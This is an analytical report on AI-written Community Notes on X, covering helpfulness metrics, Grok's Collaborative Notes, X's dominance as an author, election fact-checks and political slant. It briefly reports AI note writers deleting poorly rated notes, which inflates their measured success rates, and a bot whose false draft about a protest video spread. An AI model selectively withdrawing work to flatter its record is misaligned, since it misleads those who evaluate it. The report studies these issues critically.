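The raters' judgment of the sources matches independent ratings of the cited websites. Li and Bakker converted Media Bias/Fact Check's grades for factual reporting to a 0-to-5 scale, on which the AI notes' sources averaged 3.48 and the human notes' sources 3.21. Only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes led to graded sites. Social media platforms accounted for 29% of the ungraded links in AI notes and 42% of those in human notes. Human notes linked to X far more often (18.7% of notes, compared with 4.2% of AI notes). A lower share of rated news sites does not always mean worse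 sourcing, because a link to the original post can be the best evidence for a note about a doctored quotation.

The bot's main weakness was writing unnecessary notes. The tag "not needed" appeared in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Li and Bakker often traced this to the bot taking jokes, satire or personal opinion too literally, even though it was instructed to look for signs of humour in the author's profile and the replies.

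Raters across the platform make the same complaint. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think-tank study of public data from September 2025 to March 2026, covers all 24 AI note writers active in that period. Raters who marked AI notes as unhelpful chose "not needed" 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one example from R Street, an AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only making a pop-culture joke. Another correctly placed a public figure at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about the discussion there.

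The bot also wrongly skipped some posts. Human notes later became Helpful on 7.8% of the posts it skipped as not needing a note, and on 12.2% of those it skipped for lack of evidence.

### Topics where the advantage vanishes

Li and Bakker repeated the rating analysis for each topic. At the centre of the viewpoint axis, the AI advantage was largest on health and medicine (0.17) and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (0.15), compared with 0.11 on politics and elections. Li and Bakker suggest that the bot does best where authoritative sources are plentiful. The health estimate is uncertain, however, because it drops to 0.12 on posts with both AI-written and human-written notes, with a margin of error that includes zero.

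The advantage was statistically indistinguishable from zero on posts about AI-generated content (0.03) and science and technology (0.07), and practically zero in the mixed "other" category. The bot had no reverse image search and no tool for detecting the hidden watermarks that some image generators add. It could look for a news report that exposed a fake, but it had little evidence if nobody had written one. People did better with such posts, and 73% of the posts on AI-generated content that the bot skipped for lack of evidence later received a human note.

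There is reason to doubt R Street's view that AI note writers have a natural advantage at detecting altered images and video. R Street uses this advantage to explain why AI writers marked 39.4% of their notes as dealing with manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for people. But those figures show only how often each group wrote about manipulated media. On the closest topic in Li and Bakker's data, raters saw no clear difference in quality between AI and human notes.

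### Why the headline figures disagree

Published success rates for AI notes range from 9% to 89%, but each rate is calculated from a different, incomplete set of notes.

| Source and measure | AI notes | Human notes | Notes counted | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, Helpful rate | 13.1% | 18.0% | One bot's notes, and human notes on the same posts | The bot wrote later and got fewer ratings |
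| R Street, Helpful rate | 18.0% | 8.9% | All notes on the platform | Bots and people wrote about different posts |
| R Street, verdict success rate | 88.8% | 68.5% | Only notes with Helpful or Not Helpful status | Omits every unresolved note |
| DiResta, Helpful rate | about 9% | none given | Notes by X's own AI writers, including deleted ones | No human notes on the same posts |
| Miller and colleagues, Helpful rate | none given | 10.4% | Human notes with a final status or at least ten ratings | Omits notes that few people rated |

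#### Different posts

The human rate is twice as high in Li and Bakker's data as in R Street's, most likely because they counted notes on different sets of posts. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts that users had flagged and their bot had selected for correction. R Street counted all 392,451 human notes on the platform, including those on obscure posts, the many warnings about cryptocurrency scams, and the 17.6% that classify the post as not misleading. All 31,464 AI notes classify the post as misleading, and the bots found those posts in feeds that X had sorted by user demand.

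Li and Bakker's bot had a lower Helpful rate than human notes on the same posts, but a higher rate than 84.7% of individual human note writers. In R Street's data, raters called AI notes "helpful" only slightly more often than human notes (66.0% of individual ratings, compared with 62.8%), even though AI notes succeeded twice as often.

R Street's figures are biased against the AI notes in one way. A quarter of the AI notes dated from March 2026, the last month of the data, compared with 14% of the human notes. Some notes from that month had not yet had time to collect enough ratings.

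#### Only the resolved notes

R Street introduced the verdict success rate to separate quality from a shortage of raters:

verdict success rate = Helpful / (Helpful + Not Helpful)

For AI notes, this share is 5,673 / (5,673 + 718), or 88.8%. For human notes, it is 35,118 / (35,118 + 16,130), or 68.5%. The calculation uses only 20% of the AI notes and 13% of the human ones.

Some of the omitted notes had too few ratings, so leaving them out is reasonable. Others had plenty of ratings but support from only one side, and X's algorithm held them back for that reason. R Street excludes these too, because it considers polarisation separate from quality. But a bridging system is meant to select notes that both sides support, so a note that only one side likes has failed. Of the 22,499 AI notes that still needed more ratings, R Street classes 7,040 as under-reviewed and describes the rest, about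 15,500, as blocked for polarisation. Counting the blocked notes as failures lowers the AI success rate from 88.8% to 26%. R Street doesn't give this split for human notes, so their rate can't be corrected in the same way.

The measure also uses each note's current status. The calculation includes 6,391 AI notes and 51,248 human notes, but 7,423 AI notes and 64,971 human notes had a status of Helpful or Not Helpful at some point. About one in seven of those AI notes and one in five of those human notes therefore seem to have lost that status.

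R Street applies each bot's success rate to its under-reviewed notes and projects that 6,193 of the 7,040 would become Helpful with enough ratings. The projection is closer to an upper limit, although R Street calls it conservative. It assumes that all these notes would end up either Helpful or Not Helpful, but many notes remain unresolved after dozens of ratings because raters disagree about them.

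#### Deleted notes

DiResta and two co-authors at the publication Indicator put the Helpful rate of X's own AI writers at about 9%, counting the notes those writers had deleted. They found this was similar to the rate for other leading bots and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific human writers. Including deleted notes can change the rate a lot. If a bot submits 200 notes, deletes 100 of them after poor early ratings, and 18 of the rest become Helpful, its Helpful rate is 9% with the deleted notes and 18% without them.

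Deletion distorts the verdict success rate even more, because the notes a bot withdraws are mostly those heading for Not Helpful status. R Street doesn't mention deleted notes in its methods or its list of limitations, so their effect on its figures is unclear. The difference between its 18% and the later 9% may also reflect changes in the bots and in the posts they covered.

The 9% is not directly comparable with the 10.4% that Miller and colleagues report for human notes, because the 10.4% leaves out notes with few ratings and no final status, which the 9% includes. The same team also compared what it calls stable notes, which are those that are Helpful, Not Helpful or deleted, plus unresolved notes with enough ratings to have reached a status. On this measure, the Community Writer had the highest Helpful rate of any group of writers, although its lead over other AI note writers was only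 just significant (p = 0.037). This test is stricter than the verdict success rate because it counts deletions as failures, but the writers were still working on different posts.

#### Different bots

The average for "AI notes" also depends on which bots were active. In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that, among notes with a rating, people seemed to judge AI notes helpful as often as human ones, though results varied widely between bots. The data were limited, since bots had written fewer than 1,800 notes by the end of October. In the later R Street data, seven bots wrote about three-quarters of the AI notes, and each had a verdict success rate above 86%. Two bots that wrote few notes had rates of 32% and 46%, far below the human average.

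## Does human feedback improve AI drafts?

The AI note writers described so far work alone, and people only vote on the finished note. On 5 February 2026, X began testing Collaborative Notes, a feature that also lets contributors tell X's model, Grok, what to change. Grok writes the first draft and each revision. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, sees the feature as a way for models to learn continuously from the community. These revisions change only the notes, and training a model on the feedback would be a further step.

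Most of what researchers know about the feature comes from *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026). The paper analyses every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

### From request to locked note

When a top writer requests a note on a post, Grok looks at the post, the replies, any pictures or video, and any existing notes. It then checks the post's claims against sources and writes a draft. Automated checks reject drafts that are not in English, look like spam, have an unusual style or score low on a language model's estimate of accuracy. If a draft fails, the system tries again, up to ten times.

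Contributors rate the draft like any other note, and they can add a written suggestion. Once a version has at least five ratings, the usual matrix factorisation scores it. Grok replaces a version with Not Helpful status fairly readily, but changes a Helpful one only for a very strong reason, such as an inaccuracy.

Before publishing a rewrite, the system considers whether the story has changed, whether to adopt any suggestions, and whether the new text differs enough from the old. It discards minor or redundant changes and tells contributors whether it used their suggestions. A note's status locks after two weeks without changes.

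Each new version counts as a separate note with its own identifier and ratings, so someone who approved of the old version has to come back and rate the new one.

### What contributors ask for

Only about 5% of the feedback includes written suggestions. De and colleagues read a sample of these, developed a set of categories, and had GPT-5.5 sort the rest. On a test set, the model's labels for a suggestion's purpose agreed well with those of two human annotators. The researchers excluded 143 unintelligible suggestions, leaving 10,458.

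| Type of suggestion | What the contributor does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a claim | Disputes a fact or interpretation in the note | 40.1% |
| Policy comment | Often objects that the post needs no note | 21.4% |
| Added context | Supplies or requests missing information | 15.7% |
| Source critique | Objects to a cited source | 7.3% |
| Value judgment | Expresses a moral or political opinion | 6.7% |
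| Resistance to AI | Objects to AI-written notes in general | 4.8% |
| Editing | Proposes changes to wording or layout | 4.1% |

About a third of the suggestions are policy comments, value judgments or objections to AI, which mostly give Grok nothing to rewrite. For example, better wording will not satisfy a contributor who thinks a joke needs no correction. Nearly half of all suggestions (48.8%) contain neither a link nor a specific factual detail that anyone could check.

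De and colleagues checked which suggestions Grok adopted by giving another version of Grok the old note, the new note and the suggestion, using a prompt from X's published code. By this measure, the system fully or partly adopted 37.7% of source critiques and 31.3% of editing suggestions, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of value judgments. It also adopted specific or verifiable suggestions more often. This is a reasonable filter, since a system that adopted every strongly held opinion would let the most persistent contributors control the text.

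Contributors who rate collaborative notes are unusually active. They had given 936 ratings on average, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes in the same period. 83.3% of them had also earned the right to write notes. Their rater factors cluster more strongly at the two ends of the viewpoint axis.

### Do later versions score higher?

De and colleagues used the first phase of X's algorithm to recalculate each version's helpfulness score. A note's best and last versions both scored significantly higher than its first, though scores often fell between versions. Notes with seven or more versions gained more than notes with two or three. De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes the notes more helpful.

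The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The best version can't score lower than the first, because the first is one of the candidates. Comparing the first version with the last is fairer, but X's rules for rewriting also favour the last version. If rewriting had no effect, and scores varied only because different people happened to rate each version, a version that happened to get favourable raters would become Helpful, and the system would mostly leave it alone. A version that got unfavourable raters would become Not Helpful, and Grok would replace it with one that, on average, got more favourable raters. Last versions would then outscore first versions. The same process could make long chains of revisions look productive, since a note that starts with an unusually low score is more likely to go through many rewrites and has further to rise.

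A regression in the same study gives some idea of how much scores change between versions. It covers 285 transitions between consecutive versions in which Grok adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a score. If each post has one chain of versions, there were 19,146 − 10,600 = 8,546 transitions in total, so the regression uses about 3% of them. They also come from the notes that attracted the most attention, because a version with very few ratings gets no score.

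The coefficient on the earlier version's score is −0.67. With the other variables held constant, this means

new score = constant + 0.33 × old score

If two notes start 0.30 apart, the equation predicts that their next versions will be only 0.10 apart. De and colleagues think this is because weaker notes have more room to improve. But chance would produce the same pattern, and it probably plays a large part with so few ratings per version.

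The regression is better suited to comparing types of adopted suggestion. Score gains were larger by 0.085 when Grok had adopted a challenge to a claim, by 0.086 for a policy comment and by 0.081 for an editing suggestion. Each difference is about a fifth of the 0.40 that a note needs to become Helpful. The three estimates are practically the same size, although De and colleagues single out challenges as the most effective kind. The estimate for challenges is only the most statistically certain. The estimates for source critiques and added context were positive but not statistically significant, which in a sample of 285 doesn't mean they have no effect.

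A second regression related gains to who made the suggestions. Gains were 0.037 larger if at least one suggestion came from a contributor with an above-median number of ratings, and 0.034 smaller if at least one came from a contributor with a rater factor beyond ±0.5. Both estimates are barely significant at the usual threshold.

Neither regression can show that human feedback caused the improvement, because every transition in the sample includes an adopted suggestion. The regressions therefore don't compare these transitions with rewrites that Grok made without a suggestion, such as after a news story developed or a new search found a better source. The audience also changes from one version to the next. X could settle the question by randomly withholding some rewrites and comparing how the old and new texts do over the same period.

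### Why so few become Helpful

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI-only notes and 9.0% of human-only notes from the same period. Part of this gap could come from counting each rewrite as a separate note. There are nearly two versions per post, so if the 1.8% refers to versions, up to 3.3% of posts may have received a Helpful one, which is still far below the other two rates. The rewrites may still have improved the notes, since a note can gain a lot from a low starting point and fall short of 0.40.

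#### Too few ratings

The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI-only notes and 23 for human-only notes. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful, so at least half of the collaborative notes had no realistic chance of reaching that status, however good the text was.

Rewriting makes the shortage worse. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and by the fifth version the figure was 21.7%. If twelve people rate the first draft and Grok revises it, about five of them will rate the revision, which then needs at least five new raters to reach ten. This probably helps explain why collaborative notes take longer than other notes to reach a status.

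The shortage of ratings could explain the whole gap only if few collaborative notes had enough of them. Across all AI-only notes, 14.1% were rated Helpful, so the rate among those with enough ratings must be at least that high. If collaborative notes with enough ratings did equally well, their overall rate of 1.8% would mean that at most 13% of them had enough (0.018 / 0.141). De and colleagues don't report this share. It could be that low, given the median of five raters, but the mean was 25.7, so some of the notes had many more.

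De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version to the next. The algorithm could use ratings from people who rated both versions to estimate how much the revision had changed opinions, then adjust everyone else's earlier ratings to match. This would save raters' time, but it would also count people as supporting a text they had never read. That risk is small if only the layout has changed, but serious if Grok has changed the note's main claim.

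They also suspect that raters stay away because they dislike AI or think contributors have to write a suggestion. Dislike of AI can't explain much of the gap by itself, because AI-only notes are also labeled as AI and succeed almost eight times as often.

#### Different posts

Of the 10,600 posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other proposed note. Among posts where a collaborative note became Helpful, 65.9% had no other Helpful note. The feature therefore reaches posts that other writers leave alone, perhaps with good reason. Some may be hard to check, need no correction, or have too few readers to supply ten ratings. In the last case, the shortage of ratings results from which posts get collaborative notes.

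Such selection is likely because a draft starts with a top writer's request. A top writer who already has the evidence can write the note alone, and may request a draft mainly for posts that look difficult or not worth the effort. *Request a Note* provides some indirect support. In its data on 98,685 posts for which users had requested a note, contributors preferred to write about the more misleading posts and neglected the political content that requesters emphasised. If the same is true here, the posts without other notes are less clear-cut and more political than average, which makes cross-group approval harder to win.

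AI note writers, by contrast, can skip unpromising posts, so their 14.1% partly reflects a better choice of posts. Topic doesn't explain the difference, since collaborative notes did worse on every topic De and colleagues examined, but posts on the same topic can still vary greatly in difficulty. About 2,500 posts had both a collaborative note and another kind, so the notes could be compared on the same posts, as Li and Bakker did for their bot. De and colleagues instead compare all notes from the period, which leaves open how much of the difference comes from the difficulty of the posts.

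### Experiments on writing notes together

Controlled experiments can hold the posts constant and assign feedback at random. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) did this in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, but with the roles reversed, so that people wrote the notes and a model commented on them. They asked 893 American Democrats and Republicans to write a note on one of 40 political posts. GPT-4 then argued against the note, supported it or rephrased it, and the writers had seven minutes to revise. Another 1,354 partisans rated the original and revised notes, and could rate notes on posts from either side.

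Mohammadi and Yasseri's abstract reports the largest gains from argumentative feedback, and De and colleagues repeat this. But the result applies only to writers who took up the feedback, and the experiment did not randomise uptake. Mohammadi and Yasseri measured uptake by how closely the revised note resembled the feedback. Writers who borrow heavily from a counterargument may differ from those who ignore it. They may be more careful, for instance, or have started with a weaker note.

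In the randomized comparison, however, receiving a counterargument instead of a plain rephrasing cut the odds of a better outcome by 47% as judged by Democratic raters and by 28% as judged by Republican raters. Supportive feedback made no significant difference with either group.

Even the results on uptake don't clearly favour counterarguments. Let s be the similarity between the feedback and the revised note, with a maximum of 1. In the study's fitted model, the advantage of argumentative feedback over rephrasing at the same similarity, in log-odds, is

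Democratic raters: −1.210 + 1.070s

Republican raters: −1.944 + 2.282s

For Democratic raters, this is negative at every possible value of the similarity s. For Republican raters, it is positive only when s is above 0.85, and the average for argumentative feedback was about 0.77. None of these four coefficients is statistically significant, so the data don't show that counterarguments work better than rephrasing, even when writers use them.

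The instructions to GPT-4 may explain the poor result. It had to oppose every note, including correct ones, and it could not include links, so writers received objections without sources to check. A counterargument based on a web search might do better. Writers in the experiment took up feedback about equally often whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

People can also improve notes by working together. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, had 432 people write a note alone and then agree on a joint version with a partner over chat. Experts rated the joint notes 3.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.9 for the individual ones. Everyone worked alone first, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. However, the study randomly assigned whether partners knew each other's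 party, and this made a clear difference. The experts' ratings rose by an average of 0.76 when partners did not know and 0.16 when they did.

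## Do human raters still decide what is shown?

Human raters still decide which notes X shows, and outsiders can confirm this by rerunning the published code. But raters can only vote on proposed notes, so whoever writes most of them strongly influences which posts get corrected and what claims the corrections contain. Over the past year, AI operators, chiefly X itself, have replaced volunteers as the writers of most notes.

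### One company behind most AI notes

In November 2025, eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes that became visible each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In its running tally, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, the AI share peaked at 58.8% on 5 May and averaged 53.6% over a week in mid-May. The tally includes collaborative notes, so it slightly overstates what bots write alone.

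Community Notes depended on a small core of authors even before AI began writing notes. Indicator reported in October 2025 that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of Helpful notes in 2024 and the top 7.5% wrote half. Those authors were separate volunteers, and observers assumed that separate people also ran the bots. In May, Indicator described the bots' operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, and R Street noted in June that X had not identified them.

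The paper by Miller and colleagues and the code released with it then revealed that X ran most of the successful bots. On 16 October, DiResta and the Indicator journalists Alexios Mantzarlis and Craig Silverman reported that in September, six accounts running the Community Writer had written more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all Helpful notes.

### Same rules, unequal means

DiResta, Mantzarlis and Silverman accept that raters still filter the notes. They object that Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from the platform, but X has regained much of that power by becoming the main author of the notes. They doubt that better writing explains X's dominance, since its bots succeed about as often as other leading bots.

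They point instead to access and cost. X's own site is the one that AI notes cite most, with 8.0% of all links in R Street's data. X's engineers can search it for free, while outsiders have to pay. X can also afford dozens of drafting attempts for every Helpful note, which few unpaid developers could match, and its bots usually submit the first note on posts that other bots also cover. (DiResta runs a small AI note writer of her own, so she knows these costs at first hand but is also a competitor.)

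In Miller and colleagues' paper, X answers that the Community Writer follows the same rules as everyone else, that its code is open, and that raters have the final say. The rules are the same for each account, but X has several accounts. It made roughly 40,000 submissions in four weeks of June, or about 1,430 a day, which requires at least three accounts at the maximum quota of 500 a day each. Miller and colleagues explain that multiple accounts let them test new features while keeping the main system reliable. They mention that other operators may have several accounts too, though each additional account adds to an outsider's costs.

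The rules on training also favor X over outside developers. X forbids developers to use its interface or content to train or fine-tune a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), yet it trained CN Grok, one of the Community Writer's two drafting models, on Community Notes data. X has released training code for the small models that choose posts and delete notes, but for CN Grok the paper mentions only a published prompt. Outsiders can therefore read CN Grok's instructions but can't trace which kinds of notes it was trained to favor.

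Miller and colleagues also argue that AI fills gaps. When a post has a Helpful AI note and no human proposal, they infer that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and chose not to write another. Some may have, but human writers may also not have come across the post. Keith Coleman of X similarly told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number that appear. That number also grows when bots submit more notes at the same success rate.

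Still, X is far from fully controlling what gets proposed. Users' requests and questions fill the feeds, and in June, 41% of the posts with a Helpful note had no Helpful note written by AI.

### Are human writers leaving?

Human writers were dropping out before the first AI writer began writing notes. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month mostly fell during 2025, and that only 29% of those who started in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later.

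The number of human notes held up better. R Street counted between 54,000 and 70,000 a month from September 2025 to March 2026 and saw no sign that AI was displacing people. The March figure is the lowest, but it covers only part of the month because R Street downloaded its data on 23 March. At the same pace, the full month would have brought over 73,000, the most in the period.

By September 2026, however, people were probably writing fewer Helpful notes than before AI writers arrived. A rough estimate combines X's figures with those of its critics. By Miller and colleagues' count, the daily number of Helpful notes rose 86% between the period just before AI writers arrived and a year later. If X's bots wrote 55% of the later notes, everyone else wrote about 16% fewer per day than the earlier total. Other operators' bots wrote some of those, so human-written Helpful notes fell by roughly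 16% or more. The two sources cover slightly different weeks and may treat deleted notes differently, so the exact fall is uncertain.

AI therefore added far more Helpful notes than were lost from the decline in human-written ones, but its contribution was not purely additional. The decline could mean that people wrote less after March, or that they wrote as much but a bot's note more often came first. Once a good note is in place, people have less reason to write or rate a second one.

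### Too few ratings, or no agreement

DiResta, Mantzarlis and Silverman found that 88% of all notes have the status Needs More Ratings, a share that has been fairly stable for three years. AI writers did not create this backlog. Two months before the first one went live, Fortune (2025) covered a study that also found that most notes, more than 90%, are never published.

In June, 54% of these unresolved notes had fewer than the ten ratings they need to become Helpful. Applying that share to the 88% gives about 48% of all notes with too few ratings and about 40% with enough ratings but no agreement. More raters could help the first group but would do much less for the second.

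Even the shortage is partly a problem of distribution. R Street's totals work out at 55 ratings per AI note and 81 per human note, far above the minimum, so a minority of notes must attract most of the votes. R Street proposes directing raters to notes by writers with a strong record and estimates that this could nearly double the number of corrections shown. It would also favour the writers who already dominate. X does something similar by giving top writers' notes priority in the notifications it sends to raters. (R Street also discusses AI raters, which would transfer some of the power of approval as well.)

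There is little sign so far that AI notes have created a backlog for raters. In R Street's data, AI notes used 304 ratings for each Helpful note, compared with 908 for human notes, although the bots also had more promising posts to choose from. Among notes that reached a verdict, the median time was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. The monthly median for AI notes fell from about 7.5 hours to about 5 over the study period. The latest months look faster than they were because slow notes had not yet received a verdict. The data also end before AI writers accounted for half of all Helpful notes.

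### Election corrections that raters never approved

A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary illustrates deadlock. On the night of 3 June 2026, the Associated Press's automated feed picked up new votes for one group of candidates a minute before those for another group, which included the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates, and posts claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes. Together, the updates actually gave him 21,870, more than either of his main rivals, an AP spokesperson told PolitiFact. The Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles checked the official records and called the claim false.

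DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, examined 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Of the 60 notes, 51 debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page. AI bots wrote 13 notes without human help. When DiResta downloaded the data on 10 June, none of the 60 had Helpful status.

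Raters disagreed on nearly all of these notes, according to NoteTracker, a dashboard at Toronto Metropolitan University that puts notes with too few ratings in a separate category. DiResta concludes that a faction with a strong motive to believe a claim can block a basic fact-check of it. She doesn't break the ratings down by rater factor, so the partisan split is an inference, though a likely one for this topic.

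The same requirement also kept false notes off the posts. Eight of the 60 notes defended the rumour, and none of those became Helpful either. X's Collaborative Notes tool initially made a mistake, confirming that news sites had displayed zero new votes for Pratt without checking whether the underlying count was complete. Later versions were accurate, but raters didn't approve any version.

DiResta later built an AI note writer for the midterm elections, which she describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. It looks for note requests about US elections, and several models select posts, draft notes and check each other's work. DiResta approves every note before the bot submits it. The bot can easily check claims about polling hours and identification rules. A video of a ballot worker doing something odd is much harder to check, because someone who knows what happened has to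 explain it, and election officials are busiest when such rumours spread. Even a correct, neutrally worded note may fail to win agreement.

A larger count suggests that few corrections reached voters. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked at X posts with false claims about the midterms and found a Community Note on only 13, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The other 93.1% had none, which implies a sample of nearly 190 posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted at least four of the uncorrected claims. The article doesn't give the number of posts with proposed notes, so these figures don't show whether notes were missing because raters disagreed or because too few people proposed or rated them.

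Some political notes do become Helpful. In R Street's data, 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes on politics did, compared with 18.0% and 8.9% across all topics. DiResta wrote about the Los Angeles rumour because the system had failed on it, so we can't infer from that case how common such failures are. But X trains the largest AI writer to choose posts on which raters are likely to agree, which does little to encourage repeated attempts on divisive posts.

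### A false draft that spread without approval

Raters can keep a note from being published, but contributors see it before they vote. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of large crowds in Boston at a "No Kings" protest. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying that the video was from 2017. According to CJR, this was wrong, and NewsGuard and the BBC dated the video to the October protest. The note was never rated Helpful, but screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted, and people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. The bot eventually proposed a correction that included a screenshot of its mistake.

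The author, Zesty Walnut Grackle, had more Helpful notes than any other contributor in a ranking that Indicator published that November, with 174 out of 1,143. The human with the most had 105 out of 443.

Raters did stop other AI errors that CJR found, including a note that said Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021 and another that called him a private citizen. A NewsGuard editor told CJR that she could not remember an earlier case of an unapproved note spreading a false claim in this way. One episode is weak evidence of the risk per note, but contributors now see many more drafts because of bots, and anyone who sees a draft can screenshot it.

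### What professional fact-checkers want

Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, asked professional fact-checkers about AI-written notes in 28 interviews with 29 people between May and September 2025. The participants' organisations operated in 41 countries and all belonged to the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession. The question described language models as "soon" to be part of Community Notes, so most of the answers are expectations about a system that was not yet running. Only people who used generative AI at work could take part, and the interviews were in English, so sceptics and people from other language communities may be missing.

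Many of them welcomed AI for drafting notes, summarising contributions and finding existing fact-checks. They worried that it would invent sources, show bias, state errors confidently, and misread local politics and language. They widely agreed that AI should not publish notes without human oversight.

X's system formally meets that demand, because people vote on every note. But a rater can approve a note without opening a single link, while a fact-checker who reviews a draft has to examine the evidence. The participants saw Community Notes as a complement to their own work, suited to simple claims such as an old photo presented as new, and wanted professionals to investigate contested or high-stakes claims. They have a stake in this division of work, since platforms have replaced paid fact-checkers with Community Notes. AI-written notes still depend on their work, and Reuters, the BBC and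 the fact-checking site Snopes are among the ten sites these notes cite most.

Bozkurt and colleagues turn these views into a model in which AI sorts the posts that users flag, contributors handle the simple ones, and professionals investigate the rest. This would add expert judgment where raters tend to deadlock, but AI would make the first decision about which posts deserve an expert's attention.

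## Does cross-group rating filter out a model's political slant?

Cross-group rating can catch slant that is visible in a note, such as loaded wording or a source that one side distrusts. It is much less effective against slant in which posts get notes, because raters can't rate a note that was never written. This matters more now that X's own bots write over half of all Helpful notes, since a bias in which posts they correct would repeat across thousands of posts. R Street warned in June that a few high-volume operators could inject a consistent bias, and that the bridging requirement only partly protects against this.

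### Four places where slant can enter

| Where slant enters | Example | What someone rating a single note can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A note calls a policy "extreme" where "new" would do | Nearly all of it, because the words are on the screen |
| Choice of facts | A note on crime gives the rise since one year and omits the fall since another | Only omissions the rater already knows about or learns of from another note |
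| Choice of sources | A note on a budget cites only think tanks from one side | The cited links, but not the sources the model found and left out |
| Choice of posts | A writer corrects one party's false claims more often than equally false claims by the other | Almost nothing |

Raters can tick a reason for each of the first three problems: biased language, missing key points or unreliable sources. For the fourth, they can only tick "not needed" on an existing note, which doesn't let them object that a similar post from the other side has no note.

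### How slanted are the models?

To measure political slant, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. The raters compared the answers head to head without knowing which model wrote them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the raters made 180,126 judgments and placed nearly all of the models on the Democratic side, and Democrats and Republicans agreed about this.

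*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, followed by those from xAI, the developer of Grok. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's, which readers on average could not tell from neutral.

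The xAI result is relevant because Grok models draft most AI notes, but it dates from May 2025. A year later the Community Writer was using newer Grok models, and CN Grok's extra training may have pushed it toward language that both sides accept. The task also differs, since a model asked whether to abolish the death penalty has to weigh values. One of Alibaba's models argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A note that gives the date of a photograph leaves less room for this kind of slant. The study is a good reason to check AI notes for a left lean, but it didn't test any.

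A simple instruction to answer neutrally made models' answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans. The instruction can change which facts a model includes as well as its tone. For example, a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides. Slant in wording therefore seems fairly easy to reduce before raters see the text.

Balancing sources may be harder. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. A bot instructed to cite sources from across the spectrum, like Li and Bakker's, has to classify those sources correctly. If it misclassifies neutral reporting as left-leaning, it may add right-leaning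 sources to balance it and end up off-centre.

### How the score penalises a slanted note

With rater factors of −1 and +1 and no penalties, the note intercept is again the average of the two sides' approval rates, and the note factor is half the difference between them.

A plainly worded note that 80% of each side approves has an intercept of 0.80 and a factor of 0. Adding a jab at the right raises approval to 90% on the left and cuts it to 40% on the right, so the intercept falls to 0.65 and the factor moves to −0.25. In a pool with four left-leaning raters for every right-leaning one, a simple vote count would not show the change, because both versions would have 80% approval.

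More generally, if slant adds *a* to approval on the favoured side and takes *b* from the other,

change in intercept = (a − b) / 2

change in size of factor = (a + b) / 2

for a note that starts with equal approval on both sides. The score therefore falls only if the slant loses more approval on one side than it gains on the other. That is likely for a good note, because the favoured side has little approval left to add. A weak note can gain. If 40% of each side approves at first, and slant changes this to 80% and 10%, the intercept rises from 0.40 to 0.45. (As before, these raw approval rates are not comparable with X's cut-offs.)

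X also requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but this limit adds little protection in this example, so most of the filtering has to come from the intercept. With raters at −1 and +1, a note reaches the limit only if everyone on one side approves it and everyone on the other rejects it. With raters at −0.5 and +0.5, the limit excludes notes whose approval rates differ by 50 percentage points or more between the two sides.

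The calculation also doesn't account for why one side objects. An accurate note that 90% of the left and 40% of the right approve gets the same intercept and factor as the note with the jab. Removing slant this way therefore also loses accurate corrections. For example, by DiResta's count, 50 of the 51 accurate notes on the Los Angeles election rumour appeared to be stalled.

### Signs that the filter works on wording

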